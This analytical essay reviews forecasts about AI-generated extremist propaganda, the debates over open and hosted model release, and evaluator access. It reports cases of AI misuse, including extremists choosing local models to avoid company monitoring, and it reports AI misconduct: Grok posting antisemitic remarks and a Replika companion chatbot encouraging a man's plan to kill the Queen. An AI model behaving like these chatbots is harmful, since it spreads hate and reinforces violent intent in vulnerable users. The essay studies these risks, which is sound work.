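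Rowan Zellers, lead author on the Grover paper, argued in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* (2019) that closed models can make people less safe. Grover was good at spotting fake news because it was also good at writing it. Defenders therefore needed the model itself, while a serious adversary could train one, because the largest version of Grover had cost only $35,000. Zellers thought that letting researchers query a model without seeing its parameters would either fail to prevent misuse or hamper work on defences. But Zellers's team published only the smaller versions of Grover and shared the largest with more than 30 research teams that had applied for it.

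Solaiman and colleagues replied that their best detector for GPT-2 was built on a different model, RoBERTa. Defenders therefore did not need the generator itself to build a good detector, but they did need many samples of its output. OpenAI had published a large collection of these in May 2019.

CTEC's findings give Zellers some support against that reply. Grover's poor results on the fine-tuned models suggest that defenders need more than samples from the original model. To prepare for customised propaganda generators, they have to make some themselves, which requires either the model's parameters or a developer willing to fine-tune it for them.

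Hosted access also lets one company decide who may use a technology and who may study it. By September 2020, OpenAI had admitted very few of the tens of thousands of people who had applied to its academic programme, and it was giving priority to work on fairness and representation. That may have been sensible, but it meant OpenAI was deciding which questions about GPT-3 outsiders could investigate.

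CTEC was among the groups OpenAI gave access to, and depending on the company for access may limit how freely such a group can criticise it. According to Solaiman and colleagues, GPT-2 partners needed OpenAI's approval before publishing, which the company could refuse only on safety grounds. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomes research on the API but says it may take "appropriate actions to protect our users" when a publication concerns misuse. Even if nobody interferes, researchers who hope to test the next model have a reason to soften their criticism.

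There is no sign that OpenAI softened CTEC's findings, and McGuffie and Newhouse printed samples that reflected poorly on the company. Their reliance on OpenAI for access is more of a concern for their praise of its safeguards, because that was the easiest judgment for researchers in their position to make and they published no test to support it. Outsiders could not easily check it either, since repeating the GPT-3 study required OpenAI's permission, whereas anyone could repeat the GPT-2 study after November 2019.

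### Open weights and restricted release since then

Later proposals tried to replace the choice between open and closed release. In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models* (2022), Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani and two Stanford colleagues proposed a "foundation models review board" to review the release of large general-purpose models. If outsiders sat on such a board, they could judge whether evidence like CTEC's was serious enough to delay a model, a decision OpenAI made for itself in 2019. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), by Irene Solaiman, lead author on OpenAI's release report, describes a range of options from closed systems through staged release and hosted access to downloadable and fully open models. Solaiman connects this range to the GPT-2 release, but that does not mean it came from CTEC's findings.

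Developers have continued to publish powerful models, and the best open-weight models are now only some months behind the strongest hosted ones. In its 2024 comment to the US government, OpenAI said that anyone assessing an open-weight model should test how a malicious user could modify it, including by fine-tuning. CTEC had tested GPT-2 this way five years earlier. The similarity does not establish influence, because OpenAI did not cite the study and security researchers could easily have reached the same idea on their own.

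OpenAI also said that keeping models on its servers had allowed it, with Microsoft, to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using them. It could not have done so if the hackers had been running their own copies. This supports McGuffie and Newhouse's preference for hosted access, although the example concerns hacking rather than radicalization. In an earlier review of its experience with the API, OpenAI said that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most.

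Concern about hacking also led to the best-known restricted release since GPT-2. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so they could find and repair flaws in their software. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*, no major developer had judged a model too dangerous for the public since OpenAI withheld GPT-2. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73 percent of the time, though against weak defences. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, Anthropic could point to thousands of actual software vulnerabilities, unlike OpenAI with GPT-2.

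The GPT-2 and Mythos decisions have a documented connection through people who worked at OpenAI. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark all signed the February 2019 announcement of GPT-2 and later helped found Anthropic. CTEC's work played no visible part in Anthropic's Mythos decision, and the stated danger was not propaganda.

The argument for delaying a model's release to buy time applies differently to software flaws and propaganda. When Mythos finds a flaw in a browser, the browser's maker can fix it before attackers get a similar model, so the delay has a definite purpose and people can tell when the work is done. Propaganda has no equivalent fix, and the education and new norms that McGuffie and Newhouse recommended take years and are never finished, so it is harder to say how long a developer should hold a model back for them.

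Anthropic's restriction was short. On 9 June 2026 it released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to the public and kept Mythos 5 for vetted partners (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus saw a repeat of the GPT-2 routine, in which a company announces a danger, collects the publicity and then releases the product with some guardrails added. His suspicion is reasonable, but a restriction meant to give defenders a head start would also be short.

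The position of outside testers has changed more. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) covers METR and three other organisations. All four publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

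Neither arrangement has a documented link to CTEC, but both address the problem raised by its partnership with OpenAI. OpenAI could refuse on safety grounds to let its GPT-2 partners publish. Anthropic's agreement with METR gives testers a firmer right to publish, but in both arrangements the developers still choose who gets access.

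## Which predictions about AI propaganda held up

CTEC's two studies contain seven forecasts that later events can test. The researchers expected propaganda to take less skill and money to write, and expected extremists to succeed with little experimentation if they had a model like GPT-3 without its safeguards. They thought that extremists could fill forums with synthetic members to attract recruits, that readers would struggle to tell their posts from human ones, and that the method would work across languages. In 2019 they considered it unrealistic to detect such text in real time. The seventh, more hopeful forecast was that extremists' own distrust might weaken the effect.

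McGuffie and Newhouse worded most of their predictions cautiously, writing that extremists "could" or "may" act in a certain way, so a single case is enough to prove each one right. They were more confident about models without safeguards, calling success "likely" and seeing a significant risk of large-scale radicalization. Confirming that claim requires evidence that extremists use these models, that people read the output, and that some of those readers become more committed to violence.

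### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher and YouTuber, provided an early test in 2022, though he called it a prank. Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, describes how Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight model, on a public collection of posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, an anonymous forum known for racism and misogyny. He then had the resulting model, GPT-4chan, post about 30,000 messages on the same board in a few days, using several accounts. A person writing one post a minute for eight hours a day would need about two months to write that many.

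The board's users worked out after a few days that the accounts were bots. They first had to rule out government agents, whom they constantly suspect of posting there. Kilcher then adjusted the bots and had them start posting again.

In his 2026 handbook chapter *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Baele uses the episode to illustrate the alarming view of AI and extremism. He writes that users took a long time to notice, and that meanwhile the bots gave them many more replies that reinforced their views. The delay was only a few days, but the bots posted thousands of messages in that time.

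Baele also says that Kilcher used GPT-3, but Vee says it was GPT-J. The difference matters because OpenAI ran GPT-3 on its own servers and could have cut Kilcher off. One critic, Kathryn Cramer, said he had chosen GPT-J for that reason. If so, GPT-4chan is a clear example of what McGuffie and Newhouse meant by a copycat model.

Kilcher also published the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face later restricted access to it. By early July, 360 people had signed a statement by the Stanford researcher Percy Liang condemning the release.

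Kilcher's GPT-4chan shows that one person with technical skills could flood a forum with synthetic posts that passed as human for a while. It is weak evidence about recruitment, because the board's users already wrote similar posts and Kilcher had no movement for them to join.

### Cheaper writing and models without safeguards

Extremists have since made their own attempts. According to Baele, users of the same 4chan board turned Meta's LLaMA model into an anti-Semitic chatbot. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* (2026), report that Islamic State supporters began experimenting with generative AI in about 2023. That August, an unofficial pro-Islamic State media outlet published advice on using ChatGPT without giving oneself away. By April 2026, supporters on the group's chat server were discussing models that run on a user's own computer. One pointed out that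 these models would not send questions to a company that might report them to the authorities.

McGuffie and Newhouse were right that people would use unguarded models for extremist purposes. Their view that these models were the main danger has held up less well, because many of the known cases involve ordinary hosted services such as ChatGPT. This may be partly because a company can report misuse on its own servers, while nobody keeps a public record of what people do with downloaded models.

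A case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) shows how much of a propaganda campaign can happen out of an AI company's view. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. Later that month, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's other documents described thousands of fake accounts and the use of locally run Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen.

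The same documents described hundreds of staff, which suggests that writing was only part of the cost. Another user, connected to the Russian propaganda network Rybar, worked on proposals for covert campaigns in Africa. The most ambitious had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. Propagandists can also copy existing text, which is even cheaper than using a language model. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) examined a fake research institute whose operators used ChatGPT to write social media posts. Of 36 articles that OpenAI checked on the institute's website, 34 were copies of other people's work.

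The forecast about skill and cost was correct for writing. Running convincing accounts and finding an audience still take people and money.

### Synthetic crowds

McGuffie and Newhouse worried most about forums full of invented members, but this prediction has the weakest support so far. The closest examples come from governments and hired operators. In one campaign that OpenAI disrupted, people in several countries used ChatGPT to write articles defending an alleged cult leader under arrest in Argentina, then comments praising those articles. Most of the comments were replies to the operation's own material. OpenAI concluded that the operators seemed more interested in appearing to have engagement than in getting it. Their Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers.

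Some of the same users also requested promotional material for women's groups, with themes such as yoga and shamanism. Press reports had described such activities as a way to recruit people into the alleged cult, but OpenAI could not confirm what the groups were.

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a variation in which operators invented a crowd of American and Chinese-immigrant personas to encourage a single influencer who was criticising the United States. The tactic relies on the same appeal of apparent agreement that McGuffie and Newhouse described.

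Islamic State has long used automated accounts on Telegram to spread material and connect people with the movement, but many of these follow fixed rules and don't use a language model. Broekaert and Clarke think it highly likely that the group or its supporters will build large networks of AI-driven accounts. They quote Adam Hadley, the founder of Tech Against Terrorism, who said in July 2025 that using AI to create tens of thousands of accounts was "not so far away". Specialists were still describing such networks as a future danger five years after McGuffie and Newhouse did.

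One likely reason is that a movement with enthusiastic supporters already has people to post for it. Fake members are most useful to a group that has few real ones, but such a group will also struggle to attract newcomers to its forum.

### Telling synthetic text from human text

The expert survey by Baele and colleagues is the most direct test of whether readers can recognise synthetic extremist text. In the first task, the experts were not told that a language model had written any of the texts, and they accepted most of the fake ISIS paragraphs. In the second task they knew, but their answers were barely better than guesses, and they had little confidence in them.

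The first result shows that the fakes had the right style, and the second shows that a warning did not help much. Both results apply to short texts. CREST notes that longer outputs needed more human correction, so the survey supports the forecast better for forum posts than for manifestos. The survey also tested academics, who may miss things that a member of the movement would notice.

McGuffie and Newhouse prompted GPT-3, and CTEC had fine-tuned GPT-2 the year before, but CREST's guide introduces the survey by saying that the pair had prompted GPT-2 and that nobody had evaluated fine-tuning. CTEC had not shown its texts to readers, so Baele and colleagues still filled a gap.

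Evidence from an actual propaganda operation supports the same conclusion. PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* describes a study of a Russian propaganda site before and after it adopted AI. The range of topics on the site nearly doubled. The researchers then randomly assigned 880 American adults to read articles from one period or the other, all about Russia's invasion of Ukraine to keep the subject constant. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they agreed with the articles or how credible they found the site. A sample of that size would probably have revealed a large difference, but the result does not prove that the articles were equally persuasive.

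The forecast about detection is harder to judge. Broekaert and Clarke ran a passage from an Islamic State magazine through a detector called Pangram, which classified it as entirely AI-generated. But they tested the passage after it was published, while CTEC had doubted that anyone could catch such text as it appeared. Operators also try to hide signs of AI use. Some told ChatGPT to avoid em-dashes, which many readers associate with AI. One article reached a Ghanaian news site with its dashes deleted, which garbled a sentence.

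OpenAI can compare social media posts with text that its own model produced, which outside detectors cannot do. In several cases its investigators found exact matches and followed them to a wider network. This works only for hosted models, and only after someone has begun to investigate.

### Languages and distrust

The forecast about languages has held up best. GPT-3's Russian comments contained noticeable errors in 2020, but propagandists now use language models to conceal where they come from. The Russians behind the fake research institute wrote their prompts in Russian, generated comments mostly in English, and told ChatGPT to remove any sign of their native language. Their website, which they had not written with ChatGPT, revealed their origin by calling Germany's "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light. Islamic State supporters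 also translate with chatbots, and Broekaert and Clarke think the group's official media do too.

Extremists have been suspicious of AI, but mostly for reasons that McGuffie and Newhouse did not foresee. In March 2024, after Islamic State's attack on a Moscow concert hall, a supporter shared an AI-generated news bulletin about it. Others questioned whether Muslims could justify using a tool that had learned from unbelievers' data. Supporters kept making such videos but blurred the newsreader's face, apparently to respect a ban on imitating living beings. In June 2025, the group's Afghan branch published a magazine article declaring AI a personal religious duty. It soon withdrew that wording as a mistake but left the rest of the article in place. Some researchers attribute the withdrawal to mockery from rival jihadists.

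In these cases, distrust changed how people used AI but did not stop them from using it. Suspicion of AI companies may even make matters worse by giving extremists a reason to prefer models that no company can monitor.

The hopeful forecast fits 4chan better, since its users' suspicion helped them find Kilcher's bots. CREST suggests that opponents of extremism could exploit such suspicion by using language models to disrupt extremist forums and discourage people from visiting them. Recruiting is also harder on a forum whose members suspect one another of being bots.

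| Forecast | Verdict | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda takes less skill and money | Correct for writing, less so for finding an audience | Vee on one person's 30,000 posts |
| Unguarded models produce propaganda with little experimentation | Correct about use; success unproven | Baele on 4chan users' own chatbot |
| Synthetic forum members attract recruits | Possible, but recruitment not shown | Broekaert and Clarke, who still treat large bot networks as a future risk |
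| Readers struggle to recognise synthetic text | Largely correct for short texts | Expert survey by Baele and colleagues |
| Real-time detection is unrealistic | Unsettled | OpenAI on matching posts to its own records |
| The method works across languages | Correct | OpenAI on Russian operators writing in English |
| Extremists' distrust blunts the effect | Partly correct | Broekaert and Clarke on Islamic State's internal debates |

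### Reach and radicalization

Producing propaganda is much easier than getting people to read it. OpenAI had an unusually clean comparison in the Rybar network, where a user generated seven posts from a single prompt and six of them appeared on X under different accounts. A post from an account with over 600,000 followers received more than 150,000 views, while one from an account with 827 followers received 57. The size of the existing audience probably mattered far more than the text.

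Other campaigns had similarly modest results on social media. The videos attacking Takaichi each had fewer than ten views, and the fake research institute's posts typically attracted few readers, although its operators' Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Two campaigns did better by placing articles on established news sites in Argentina and several African countries, which gave them access to the sites' existing readers.

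These cases come from companies that choose what to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers influence operations as one of seven areas of misuse, says that its cases are the most notable ones, not typical ones. Such reports show that misuse happens but not how common it is.

Evidence of radicalization is even scarcer. Broekaert and Clarke found little sign that AI-made propaganda and translation had increased Islamic State's audience, recruitment or violence. They conclude that AI has made the more likely threats, such as propaganda and attack planning, only moderately worse, though it has made the worst cases more severe. The effects they describe fall far short of the large-scale radicalization that McGuffie and Newhouse feared.

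Broekaert and Clarke also warn that small gains can add up, and that even a handful of additional supporters could have lethal consequences. Such an effect would be very hard to detect. Suppose a movement gains 50 recruits in a typical year and better translations bring in five more. If recruits join independently, chance alone will usually move the yearly total by about seven in either direction (the square root of 50), which is enough to hide the extra five. The lack of visible harm is therefore weak evidence against a small effect, though it is better evidence against a large one, because a doubling of recruitment would be difficult to miss.

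Siegel and Doty, two researchers whom Baele quotes, claimed in 2023 that AI tools were "much more effective for radicalisation, recruitment, and retention" than earlier propaganda. Neither the expert survey nor the company reports support a comparison that strong. Baele considers both the alarming and the reassuring view too simple, and argues that AI strengthens both extremists and powerful states.

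### What the forecasts missed

CTEC studied text, but extremists have made much of their AI propaganda in other forms. Islamic State supporters started with images and moved on to news videos and religious chants. During riots in Dublin, far-right groups shared obviously artificial pictures of tall, muscular white Irishmen protesting together, which Baele thinks still conveyed the story they wanted to tell. This weakens the assumption, central to CTEC's work, that synthetic propaganda must pass as genuine to be useful. AI-made extremist songs have spread less widely. According to VOX-Pol's *Assessing the Role of GAI Music in the Context of Extremism*, they circulate mainly on a few far-right sites and Telegram, and attract limited interest even there.

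McGuffie and Newhouse also assumed that developers would supply the safeguards. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted anti-Semitic remarks and praised Hitler in replies to users. xAI apologised and blamed an update to the chatbot's instructions that was active for about 16 hours. In CTEC's QAnon test, a few lines of text had changed the opinions GPT-3 expressed. This weakness is more serious when the lines come from the developer, because they affect everyone who uses the chatbot, including people who never asked for extremist material.

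The most serious omission may be private conversation between a chatbot and its user. McGuffie and Newhouse came close to this when they built a question-and-answer system that replied like a QAnon believer, but they were thinking mainly of recruiters using a model to imitate a crowd. On Christmas Day 2021, fifteen months after their paper, Jaswant Singh Chail set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had held long conversations with a companion chatbot on the app Replika, which Baele says played a part in his resolve. The chatbot was built to be agreeable, not to radicalize him, and it encouraged what he already wanted to do.

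Other people have asked chatbots about violence after adopting an extremist cause. In April 2025, police in Vienna arrested an 18-year-old Islamic State sympathizer whose ChatGPT history contained violent fantasies and questions about explosives, though investigators found no imminent plot. A year later, the start-up Throughline announced a service for OpenAI that would offer support from people and chatbots to users who show signs of radicalization.
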